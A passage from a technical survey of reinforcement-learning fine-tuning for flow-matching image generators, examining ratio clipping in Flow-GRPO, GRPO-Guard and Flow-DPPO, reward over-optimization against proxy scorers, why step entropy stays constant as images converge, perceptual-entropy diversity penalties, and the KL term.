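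These percentages are calculated as if the noise z were independent of the update. If the model has just trained on a favoured image, its mean has moved toward that image, so the real ratio will be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

### How the noise schedule changes the ratio

The same change in the network's velocity affects k differently at each timestep. If the velocity changes by u, Flow-GRPO's sampler gives

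k = ½·Δ·(1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t))²·‖u‖²

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and steps of equal size, k is proportional to (1 − t)/t. A change that gives k = 1 at t = 0.5 gives k = 0.11 at an early step (t = 0.9) and k = 9 at a late one (t = 0.1), an 81-fold difference. A single clip range will therefore be too loose for early steps, too tight for late ones, or both.

DanceGRPO's constant noise has much less of this problem. With ε = 0.3 and 25 equal steps, k only about doubles between t = 0.9 and t = 0.1.

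### What happens when the code averages log-probabilities

The log-probability of a step is a sum over every coordinate of the compressed image. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical Flow-GRPO code stores the average instead. With D coordinates, averaging changes the mean of the log-ratio to −k/D and its standard deviation to √(2k)/D. Ratios then stay extremely close to 1, so the clip range has to be tiny too. *GRPO-Guard* used a clip range of 0.0001 for both its Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO baselines, whereas 0.2 is common in other GRPO work.

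For an image with 65,536 coordinates, as in Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 512 × 512, and k = 50, the averaged log-ratio has mean −0.00076 and standard deviation 0.00015. The upper limit of 0.0001 is more than five standard deviations above the mean, so clipping almost never limits the update from a favoured image. The lower limit of −0.0001 is also more than four standard deviations above the mean, so clipping removes the gradient from almost every disfavoured image.

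A different value of k would not bring the upper limit into play. Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

(6.55 + k)/√(2k), where 6.55 = 0.0001 × 65,536

This distance has a minimum of 3.6, at k = 6.55, so fewer than two steps in 10,000 would exceed the limit at any k. With summed log-probabilities and δ = 0.2, that share can reach 27%.

Averaging also hides how far the model has moved. At k = 50, a typical summed ratio would be e^(−50), and the gradient for favoured images would be almost zero. The averaged ratio is 0.9992, which barely reduces the gradient.

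A value of 50 for k is plausible. Wang and colleagues trained a tiny debugging model with the Stable Diffusion 3 architecture to produce images that compress well. Their figures for the last denoising step imply about 16,400 coordinates and k ≈ 44. The average log-ratio was −0.0027, exactly as their formula predicts, but the variance was about twice the prediction. They started the model from random parameters, so k could be quite different in a full-sized run.

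### GRPO-Guard's diagnosis and remedy

*GRPO-Guard* (2025), from a team at Sun Yat-sen University, Kuaishou and other institutions, found the problem in Flow-GRPO runs. The ratios averaged less than 1 and varied more at late, low-noise steps. Clipping at the lower limit occurred mostly at the final step, and no ratio exceeded the upper limit. These results match the calculation for averaged log-probabilities.

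The paper argues that the missing upper limit leads to reward hacking, which it calls implicit over-optimization. Clipping doesn't limit updates toward favoured images at any timestep, even when the scorer overrates those images.

The remedy has two parts. Ratio normalization, or RatioNorm, adds k to the log-ratio to remove the downward shift, then multiplies by the step's standard deviation:

log ρ̂ = w·(log ρ + ‖d‖²/(2w²)) = d·z

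The result is centred on zero, and its spread depends on how far the mean has moved but no longer on w. The two limits should now clip similar numbers of steps. They did in the measured runs, and clipping was also more even across timesteps.

The second part reweights the gradients. Normalization already removes most of Flow-GRPO's extra weight on late steps, much as TempFlow-GRPO's noise weighting does. The remaining weight is proportional to the step size Δ, so GRPO-Guard divides each step's loss by Δ. Gradient magnitudes differed between timesteps by a factor of about 20 in Flow-GRPO, and GRPO-Guard reduced this to about 2.5.

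GRPO-Guard balances the limits and probably also makes them much tighter. Its clip range was 0.000002 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.000004 for PickScore. If it averages over coordinates as Flow-GRPO does, then for a step of 0.1 from t = 0.5, a range of 0.000002 puts each limit one standard deviation from the centre when k is only 0.18. In Flow-GRPO, the lower limit does not reach half of the steps until k is about 6.6. GRPO-Guard would therefore start to restrain the model after a much smaller change.

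### Proxy rewards and gold scores in the GRPO-Guard experiments

GRPO-Guard compares its method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, both without a KL term. To detect reward hacking, it calculates a "gold score" from three image-scoring models: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Each model's score is divided by the untrained generator's score and the results are averaged, so the untrained generator has a gold score of 1. The three models scored images for the PickScore validation prompts. The gold-score curves during training on GenEval and text rendering use PickScore instead of these three models.

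In this table, the first number in each pair is for the baseline and the second is for GRPO-Guard after the same number of training steps.

| Model and training reward | Training steps | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 480 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 / 23.3 | 1.16 / 1.20 |
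| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 540 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 1.02 |

On the rule-based rewards, the baselines show the pattern the paper set out to explain. Flow-GRPO, for example, raised the proxy reward, text accuracy, from 0.58 to 0.94, but its gold score fell by 12%. GRPO-Guard reached almost the same accuracy, and its gold score fell by only 1%. Because the accuracies are so close, GRPO-Guard did not keep its gold score simply by learning less.

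On GenEval with Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard's gold score still finished 11% below the untrained model's, so balanced clipping recovered only about a third of the lost score.

GRPO-Guard improved the gold score most on FLUX with DanceGRPO, whose constant noise makes ratios vary much less across timesteps. This suggests that the missing upper limit or the loose clip range causes more of the damage than uneven ratios do.

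The learning rate is another possible explanation. The baselines used 0.0003, while GRPO-Guard used 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion and 0.0002 on FLUX. GRPO-Guard changed the rate because normalization alters the size of the gradients, but a lower rate may itself limit the damage. A baseline with the lower learning rate and a tighter clip range would separate these effects.

An ablation on text rendering gives some evidence of what each part does. Correcting the mean of the log-ratio alone considerably slowed the fall in the gold score. Evening out the variance helped further but also slowed the rise in the proxy reward. TempFlow-GRPO's weighting raised the proxy reward faster than the baseline, but the gold score began to fall much earlier.

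The gold score is a set of proxies, so it can rise even when images have defects. In the PickScore experiment, Flow-GRPO's gold score rose by 16%, yet its sample images in the paper have distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across seeds. A separate human evaluation of 100 image pairs favoured GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall quality for the GenEval and text-rendering models.

### Limiting the divergence instead of the ratio

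Ping and colleagues argue that a deeper problem remains after normalization, because a ratio depends on the noise in one sampled step as well as on how far the model has moved. At k = 0.5, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 1, while the clipping limits for δ = 0.2 are only −0.22 and 0.18. Clipping could therefore ignore one image and keep another even though the model has changed by the same amount for both.

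Flow-DPPO therefore uses k itself, which the two means determine exactly. It blocks the gradient for a step only if k exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further away:

- For a favoured image, this means that the ratio is already above 1.
- For a disfavoured image, it means that the ratio is already below 1.

Updates in the other direction continue, so the model can still correct an excessive change. When Ping and colleagues removed this exception, training collapsed.

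They trained three models on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, and generated images for the PickScore prompts to check whether training had worsened results on other prompts. Their comparison includes an independent test of GRPO-Guard. The last three columns of the table below are for the PickScore prompts.

| Model and method | GenEval2 | CLIP score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
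| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untrained | 12.4 | 0.244 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 0.252 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 0.265 | 19.94 | 0.214 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 0.265 | 20.45 | 0.253 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B, untrained | 25.4 | 0.254 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 0.264 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 0.230 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 0.278 | 21.27 | 0.285 |
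| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 23.3 | 0.276 | 21.91 | 0.304 |
| Flow-GRPO | 87.8 | 0.291 | 21.85 | 0.311 |
| GRPO-Guard | 87.6 | 0.286 | 21.03 | 0.276 |
| Flow-DPPO | 90.7 | 0.290 | 21.60 | 0.300 |

GRPO-Guard beats Flow-GRPO on every score on Stable Diffusion, but does worse on every score on both FLUX models. On FLUX.2 Klein, its held-out scores fall well below those of the untrained model, and it ends with a higher KL divergence from the reference model than Flow-GRPO does.

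This result suggests that GRPO-Guard's protection depends on its settings, but it does not refute the original experiments, because the conditions differed. Ping and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every method, higher than in GRPO-Guard's own settings, and trained on three random steps from the first half of the path. Ratios vary less between those steps, so normalization had less to correct.

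Flow-DPPO does better than Flow-GRPO on all four scores for Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2 Klein. On FLUX.1-dev, its GenEval2 score is higher but all three held-out scores are slightly lower, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

Flow-DPPO's advantage is clearest when the model trains on each batch twice. The ratio-clipping methods levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. A better constraint should matter most here, because the model has moved further from the one that made the images.

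### Other ways to rescale the ratio

Wang and colleagues keep the ratio but predict its distribution from k. They subtract the predicted mean from the averaged log-ratio, divide by the predicted standard deviation, and rescale the result so that its standard deviation equals the clip range. With a range of 0.2, about 16% of steps should then fall beyond each clipping limit.

However, that share stays about the same whether the model has changed a little or a lot, so the rescaled ratio cannot limit the size of a change by itself. Wang and colleagues limit it separately by reducing the weight of any timestep at which the predicted shift exceeds a budget.

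On a tiny model, a related form of clipping reduced the shift at the last step by more than 98% with almost no effect on the reward. On a larger text-to-image model, the reported text accuracy and PickScore were higher than with the strongest earlier stabilizer. The model was trained on those same two scores, so the improvements don't show whether reward hacking decreased.

Another option is to calculate a ratio for each part of the image. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) divides a step's log-probability among the tokens, or patches, that the network processes. A clip range of 0.2 worked best in its tests, and 0.1 and 0.3 generalized worse. A range much larger than 0.0001 makes sense for smaller units. If k = 50 were spread equally over 1,024 tokens and log-probabilities were summed within each token, a token's log-ratio would have a standard deviation of 0.31, and many tokens would fall outside limits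 near 0.2 on both sides.

Ratio clipping does not require step probabilities. FPO and AWM clip a ratio that they estimate from the change in the flow-matching loss, according to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026). Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit to control entropy, should have little effect in a run where no ratio reaches that limit.

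### Reusing images from earlier models

Importance ratios cause more trouble when the images come from a much older version of the model. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps high-scoring images in a buffer and trains on them again to reduce sampling. The buffer holds at most one image per prompt, along with the path that produced it. When training reuses a prompt from the buffer, the model generates one image fewer than usual and the stored image completes the group. Stored rewards decay over time, so newer images gradually replace older ones.

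A straightforward correction would compare the updated model with the older model that made the image. But this ratio includes every change since then, and clipping discarded more than 40% of the stored samples. Zhang and colleagues separate the two comparisons:

- The clipped ratio still compares the updated model with the model at the start of the current update.
- A separate weight corrects for the image's age. It is the probability of the whole path under the model at the start of the update, divided by its probability under the older model.

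This reduced the share of clipped samples to 11.8%. Without the weight, training eventually diverged.

The last denoising steps add so little noise that even a slight change in the model makes an old step extremely unlikely, and the weight for the whole path becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues therefore discard the end of each stored path and regenerate it with the current model.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the video model Wan2.1, OP-GRPO needed an average of 34.2% of Flow-GRPO's training steps to reach the same final reward. Drawing 5% of samples from the buffer of stored images made convergence only 23.1% faster, while drawing 25% sped it up more but risked divergence.

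The loss of image quality seems to depend more on how much the reward has risen than on the number of training steps. After 1,020 steps on GenEval, OP-GRPO scored 0.88 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, but OP-GRPO's ImageReward was lower (1.21 against 1.37). At their best checkpoints, the two methods had nearly the same GenEval score (0.96 and 0.95) and ImageReward (1.13 and 1.12). Reusing images raised the GenEval score sooner, but most of the loss of image quality also came sooner.

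### Whether better clipping prevents over-optimization

Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that sampled the current batch. For the next batch, the comparison starts again from the updated model. Small changes can therefore add up over hundreds of batches even if clipping works perfectly, and a flawed reward can keep pushing them in the same direction. The KL term, by contrast, always measures the distance from the original model.

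The experiments suggest that these methods delay reward hacking and reduce its damage but do not prevent it. In Ping and colleagues' runs, held-out scores rose and then fell with every method, though they fell less with Flow-DPPO. The GRPO-Guard paper acknowledges that its method cannot eliminate hacking that comes from the reward model itself. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also found that modified clipping only delayed hacking.

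There is no comparable evidence about diversity. *GRPO-Guard* shows more varied faces than Flow-GRPO in sample images from the PickScore run, but does not measure the difference. Ping et al. and Zhang et al. report scores for quality, preference and prompt match, none of which compares images from different seeds.

OP-GRPO's buffer keeps only one high-scoring image per prompt and reinforces it repeatedly. This limit preserves a variety of prompts, but it may encourage the model to produce that one composition more often. One could test this by comparing Vendi scores for prompts that entered the buffer with scores for similar prompts that did not.

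## Why policy entropy stays constant while images converge

Clipping can slow a model's changes, but it doesn't show whether the images are becoming more alike. Researchers training language models watch for this kind of convergence by tracking entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. The entropy of a flow-matching model's steps is just as easy to calculate, but it stays the same however similar the images become.

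### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on. The entropy of the choice is

H = −Σ_i p_i·log p_i

Four choices with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy H of 1.28, so the effective number of choices, e^H, is 3.6. If training raises the first probability to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the effective number of choices falls to 1.2.

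In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain, according to a June 2025 summary of the paper. They fit the relationship as R = −a·e^H + b, where R is performance and H is entropy, and conclude that performance gains use up entropy until none is left.

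Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, confirm that lower entropy goes with less varied answers, but they question whether higher accuracy requires losing entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on a competition test kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. Token entropy therefore seems to be a good indicator of lost variety but a weaker one of performance.

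Researchers have several ways to keep it up:

- An entropy bonus adds a multiple of H to the training objective.
- Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit, for example from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, so this limit mainly holds back rare tokens that turned out well.
- Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on tokens for which probability and advantage are both high, because reinforcing a choice that is already likely narrows the distribution. Clip-Cov drops the gradient for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probability.

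In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Higher prevented the collapse. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*: clipping updates with positive advantages lowers entropy, while clipping those with negative advantages raises it. The covariance methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, did better than Clip-Higher in Cui and colleagues' own tests. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the training library's documentation, gives a 32-billion-parameter model's average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks: 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with Clip-Higher, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov.

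### Why the entropy of a denoising step cannot change

A denoising step is also a random choice, a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t²Δ in each of d coordinates, so it has an entropy too. Entropy is the average of −log p, which here is

−log p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) = ‖x_s − μ_θ‖²/(2σ_t²Δ) + (d/2)·log(2πσ_t²Δ)

The sampled image is x_s = μ_θ + σ_t·√Δ·z, so the first term equals ‖z‖²/2. Since z has d independent coordinates, each with variance 1, the average of that term is d/2. The entropy is therefore

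H = d/2 + (d/2)·log(2πσ_t²Δ) = (d/2)·log(2πe·σ_t²Δ)

The network's weights affect only μ_θ, which has cancelled out. The entropy therefore depends only on the image size and the noise schedule, both fixed before training starts. Tan and colleagues prove this for Flow-GRPO, but the same argument applies to DanceGRPO and any other sampler whose schedule fixes the amount of fresh noise.

The formula is still useful for comparing timesteps. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and ten equal steps, the entropy per coordinate is 1.01 at t = 0.9, −0.09 at t = 0.5 and −1.19 at t = 0.1. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and only the differences matter.) *E-GRPO* uses the formula this way and merges consecutive low-entropy steps into one longer step, which increases Δ and therefore the fresh noise. But these entropies would be the same for an untrained model and for one that draws the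 same face for every seed.

An entropy bonus should therefore have no effect, because the gradient of a constant is zero. But it may have one in practice if the code estimates entropy by averaging −log p_θ over steps that the old model sampled. That average equals the constant entropy plus the KL divergence between the old step and the updated one. Maximizing it would reward the model for moving away from its previous version in any direction, which could destabilize training without making the images more varied.

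### The entropy of a step, a path and the final images

A path consists of the starting noise and every noisy image up to the finished one. Its entropy is the entropy of the starting noise plus the entropies of all the steps. Each of these is fixed, so the path's entropy is too.

For a language model, the path is the output. Every sampled token appears in the answer, so if the tokens become more predictable, the answers do too. An image generator discards all the intermediate images and keeps only the last one. The entropy of its path therefore divides into two parts:

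H(path) = H(final image) + H(rest of the path, given the final image)

The total entropy stays constant, but the entropy of the final images can fall if the entropy of the paths given the final image rises by the same amount. This happens when a growing number of different paths lead to the same image.

A toy sampler that makes a one-pixel image in two steps shows this. The starting value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The first step keeps this value and adds noise of 0.5. The second step moves the pixel to +1 if the result is positive and to −1 if it is negative, then adds noise of 0.1. Half the images end up near +1 and half near −1. Suppose the reward favours +1, and training changes the network so that the second step always moves the pixel to +1.

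| Entropy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Second step | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Whole path | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Final image | −0.19 | −0.88 |

The sampler adds as much noise as before, but one of the two kinds of image has disappeared. The entropy of the final image falls by log 2, or 0.69, which is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely options.

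Only this last entropy describes the variety a user would notice. It is the hardest to calculate because it requires the probability density of finished images, which a flow-matching model does not provide directly. Tan and colleagues mention several methods that approximate or control this entropy, for example with a learned critic or an estimate of the velocity field's divergence, but they look for a method that needs less computation.

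### Constant entropy in a Flow-GRPO run

Tan and colleagues tracked a Flow-GRPO run and found that policy entropy and the variance of the compressed images stayed nearly constant while variance fell in pixel space and in the features the reward model uses.

The constant entropy confirms the proof but adds little to it. The paper's lemma defines the variance of compressed images as the variance of one step given the previous image. The schedule fixes that variance too, so if that is what the plot shows, the plotted value could not have changed either. The falling variance in the other two spaces is the informative result.

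An entropy bonus did not help. With a bonus weight of 0.05 in Flow-GRPO, the trained FLUX model was about as uniform as without it, and its aesthetic score fell from 6.31 to 5.97. A term with no gradient should not have lowered that score. The unintended push away from the previous model, described above, might explain the drop, although the paper doesn't say exactly how the bonus was estimated. With DDPO, the older policy-gradient method, variety still declined at a weight of 0.05, and training soon became unstable at 0.10.

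### Whether the policy gradient seeks a single mode

If policy entropy doesn't drive the convergence, something else must. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the policy gradient, which they describe as mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates on one peak of a distribution and ignores the others. Their argument starts from a target distribution over paths:

p_A ∝ p_old·exp(A)

This is the old model's distribution, reweighted in favour of paths that led to images with high advantages. They then show that, within one update, the gradient of the expected advantage equals the gradient of

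−KL(p_θ ‖ p_A) + KL(p_θ ‖ p_old)

The first term pulls the model toward the target. It is the "reverse" form of KL because the trained model comes first in the divergence, and this form is often described as mode-seeking.

The algebra is correct, but Tan and colleagues are wrong to call the second term a regularizer that ties the model to the old one. The term's sign is positive, so maximizing the expression pushes the model away from the old one, except at the very start of an update, when the term has no gradient. Only clipping or a separate penalty can keep the two models close.

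*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the usual intuition about reverse KL, that it makes a model choose one peak of a target with several, assumes the model has only a single peak. That assumption may not hold here, because a flow-matching model can represent many peaks. If it matches p_A exactly, it keeps every kind of image that the old model produced. Suppose the old model draws two kinds of portrait equally often, with advantages of 0.2 and −0.2. The target then favors the first kind by e^0.4 to 1, or about 60 to 40. If both kinds have the same advantage, the odds stay even.

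Repeated updates can still make the images converge. If the gap of 0.4 persisted through ten exact updates, the odds would reach e^4, and the favoured portrait would make up 98% of the images. In this account, the images converge because each target is narrower than the last, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that when training uses a weak KL penalty, forward and reverse KL can both lead to a single high-reward region, because the target itself is concentrated there. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the model's limits also matter, since with a weak penalty, a model that cannot reach the target tends to collapse onto part of it.

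Tan and colleagues found that the spread of the target p_A shrank during their run, along with the variance of rewards and the diversity of samples. This fits their account, but it would also fit almost any other explanation of convergence.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different one. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

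p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the average. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so common outcomes gain faster. Suppose two good pictures each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while a bad one earns 0 and has probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, and both good pictures have an advantage of 0.2. But the rates are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common picture pulls ahead even though the other is just as good.

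The collapse effect that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable weakens as the bad picture disappears, because the advantages approach zero. If all outcomes earn the same reward from the start, the policy does not change. The proof also relies on a softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities, whereas an image generator takes Gaussian steps.

Their experiments still suggest that an entropy bonus may not preserve diversity. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group led the model to cover all four. No two generated images are identical, so applying this method to images would require a rule for which ones count as the same outcome.

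The two accounts differ about images that earn equal rewards. Exact reweighting keeps their relative proportions the same, while Sinha and colleagues' dynamics increase the relative share of whichever is already more common. Training a flow-matching model on a reward that scores two kinds of picture equally, such as red and blue cars, would help distinguish the two accounts.

### Perceptual entropy and the two penalties

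Tan and colleagues' remedy is to measure the effect of the noise on what a picture shows. At each step, they take the sampled image x_s and the mean μ_old from which the sampler drew it, decode both into pixels, and pass them through a vision network. Writing φ for the combined decoding and encoding, they define

−log p_perc = ‖φ(x_s) − φ(μ_old)‖²/(2σ_t²Δ) + constant

The perceptual entropy is the average of this quantity over steps and images. It is large when the fresh noise changes the features a lot relative to the noise's size. Without φ, the same expression would be ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, as in the proof above.

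They turn it into two penalties on low diversity, known as Perc-EC and Perc-VC. Both change the reward of each image before GRPO calculates the advantages. With avg_t for the average over the image's steps, the shaped rewards are

R_EC = R − λ·avg_t[log p_perc]

R_VC = R − λ·avg_t[log p_perc − log p_θ]

Perc-EC gives images a higher reward the more the noise changed their features. Perc-VC subtracts the corresponding quantity for the compressed image, so it rewards feature changes larger than the size of the noise draw would suggest. Tan and colleagues first tried maximizing the entropy as a separate loss, but it competed with the reward and made training unstable. Including the entropy in the reward instead requires no gradient through the vision network and increases the time per iteration by only 1% to 3%.

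Tan and colleagues show that perceptual entropy approximates the variance of the features after one step, provided that φ is nearly linear over the range of the noise. That condition is doubtful for early steps, where Flow-GRPO's fresh noise can have a standard deviation of 0.66. Perceptual entropy is also not strictly an entropy, because its formula omits how φ stretches and compresses distances, which a true density in feature space would have to include.

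It also describes single steps, not final images. An image gets the bonus if noise changed its features during generation, whether or not it resembles the others in its group. In principle, a model could increase its bonus by moving toward noisy images to which the vision network is especially sensitive, and still produce the same final image each time. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalties preserve variety.

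### Results on FLUX

Tan and colleagues compared the penalties with other controls by training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with about 37,500 prompts. The table gives Vendi scores in DINO and CLIP feature space, again from 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The label after each penalty gives the network that supplied φ.

| Method | PickScore | Vendi, DINO | Vendi, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX | 0.226 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
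| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| With KL term, β = 0.001 | 0.233 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| With entropy bonus | 0.240 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| With Clip-Higher | 0.240 | 3.01 | 1.90 |
| With Clip-Cov | 0.241 | 3.42 | 1.98 |
| With KL-Cov | 0.243 | 3.47 | 1.86 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 (PickScore) | 0.246 | 3.61 | 2.17 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 (PickScore) | 0.240 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 (PickScore) | 0.235 | 6.41 | 6.73 |
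| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 (DINO) | 0.237 | 6.88 | 3.94 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 (DINO) | 0.233 | 6.72 | 5.18 |

Flow-GRPO lowered the DINO Vendi score by 45% from the untrained model's value. The strongest form of Perc-EC in PickScore's feature space raised the score to 6.41, above the untrained model's value, but kept only about half of the gain in PickScore.

Comparing runs with the same PickScore is more informative, because a method can preserve diversity simply by learning less. At a PickScore of 0.240, the Vendi score was 2.74 with the entropy bonus, 3.01 with Clip-Higher and 4.10 with Perc-EC. At 0.233, Perc-EC preserved far more diversity than the KL term (6.72 versus 3.64), though a different KL weight would give a different balance between reward and diversity.

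The mildest form of Perc-VC comes closest to an improvement without tradeoffs. It beat Flow-GRPO on all six quality scores and all six diversity scores, but recovered only about a third of the DINO Vendi score that Flow-GRPO had lost.

Clip-Higher's small effect makes sense if, as in the GRPO-Guard experiments, ratios rarely reach the upper limit. The results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which select steps by the covariance between log-probability and advantage, are more surprising. At a given timestep, the log-probability of a freshly sampled step depends only on the length of its noise draw, so a high covariance doesn't indicate whether the model is losing diversity. KL-Cov nonetheless matched Flow-GRPO's PickScore with a higher Vendi score, 3.47 against 2.82. It may have helped by restraining the updates on many steps, regardless of which ones. Tan and colleagues applied it to 25% of steps,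 whereas *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains language models, applies it to 2% of tokens. The gap is even larger for Clip-Cov. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, lists a ratio of 0.0002 for one of its runs.

An ablation raises a similar doubt about Perc-EC itself. When Tan and colleagues replaced perceptual entropy with ordinary policy entropy in the shaped reward, the average DINO distance between images was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for Flow-GRPO and 0.66 for the full method. More than half of the improvement therefore came with policy entropy, which their own proof shows depends only on the length of the noise draw. This term adds random variation to the reward, which may weaken the pressure toward any one kind of picture. Adding plain random numbers to the reward instead would test this.

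Twenty volunteers also compared sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO without knowing which method had produced each set. They chose Perc-EC as more diverse in 82% of judgements and preferred it overall in 64%. On quality, they favoured Perc-EC in 38% of judgements and Flow-GRPO in 43%. The study had only 20 pairs of image sets, and the volunteers were students and researchers who knew text-to-image generation.

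The evidence outside FLUX is more limited. Tan and colleagues found that the penalties maintained within-group feature variance under DDPO training, and that Perc-EC also did so on the video model Wan2.1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Perc-EC raised the GenEval score from 0.95 to 0.97, but they report no diversity score for that experiment.

### Shared encoders and the overall score

Some penalties use the same vision network as the reward or the diversity metric. A penalty computed on DINO features can raise a DINO Vendi score by making images differ in ways that mostly affect those features. PickScore's encoder is fine-tuned from CLIP, so PickScore penalties and CLIP metrics overlap in a similar way.

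The results show signs of this. At λ = 0.10, Perc-EC in DINO space has a higher DINO Vendi score than Perc-EC in PickScore space (6.72 against 6.41) but a lower CLIP Vendi score (5.18 against 6.73). The overlap does not explain all of the improvement over Flow-GRPO, because each version also scores well above Flow-GRPO when the other network is used to measure diversity. The most convincing figures are therefore the DINO scores for penalties that used PickScore's encoder and the CLIP scores for penalties that used DINO.

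The paper's main comparison uses an "overall" score, on which the strongest Perc-EC run gets 0.755 and Flow-GRPO gets 0.347. Tan and colleagues rescale each metric so that the worst method in a table gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the results for quality and diversity. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the table. Untrained FLUX scores 0.195 in one table and 0.285 in another, although its images are the same. Tan and colleagues also report no spread across repeated runs, and they tuned λ over three values but list only one setting for each rival method.

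The second table compares released models, and Qwen-Image has the lowest diversity on every measure. Its Vendi score of 2.77 in DINO space is close to that of FLUX after Flow-GRPO. The table doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning caused this, because it includes no version of Qwen-Image from before post-training. Qwen-Image's developers also say they used GRPO only for small refinements. Diversity can also differ considerably between models for other reasons. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 6.78 and Large scores 5.53, though the paper lists the same type of post-training for both.

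### Learning the variance, or pushing samples apart

The entropy of a step is constant only because the schedule fixes the variance. If the network predicted the variance as well as the mean, training could change the entropy, and an entropy bonus would have a nonzero gradient. But the bonus could still raise policy entropy without making the images more diverse. In the toy sampler, the network could add more noise to the first step while the second step still moved every pixel to +1. The network could also increase the bonus by adding noise to fine detail, where it is least useful.

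Another option is to push samples apart while the model generates them. *LaDi-RL* generates a compressed plan for solving a problem by denoising, with the same fixed-variance steps as Flow-GRPO. During training, a repulsive force separates plans for the same question when they come close together, and it weakens over the denoising steps. The trained model solved more problems on the first attempt than one trained token by token. It also beat the original model when both had many attempts, which suggests that it kept a variety of solutions. The method also changes how rewards reach the plans, so the repulsion may not account for all of the improvement.

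For images, repulsion would act directly on the differences within a group, which neither policy entropy nor perceptual entropy measures. But it would only make the training samples more varied. If the reward still favoured one kind of picture, the updates would too, and when the model runs without repulsion after training, its images could still converge.

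## The KL term and other ties to the original model

Entropy bonuses and repulsion are meant to add variety during training, whereas the KL term is there to preserve the variety the original model already has, by penalizing the trained model for moving away from it.

### What the penalty measures at each timestep

For each step, the KL term takes the same form as the divergence k in the discussion of clipping, with the reference model in place of the old one. Liu and colleagues write it in the Flow-GRPO paper as a weighted squared difference of velocities:

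KL = ω_t·‖v_θ − v_ref‖², with ω_t = (Δ/2)·(1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t))²

Calculating it takes one extra evaluation, of the reference model, for every step in the gradient.

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, ω_t simplifies to (Δ/2)·(1/a + a/2)²·(1 − t)/t. The weights below assume steps of equal size, with ten steps for Flow-GRPO and 25 for DanceGRPO's sampler.

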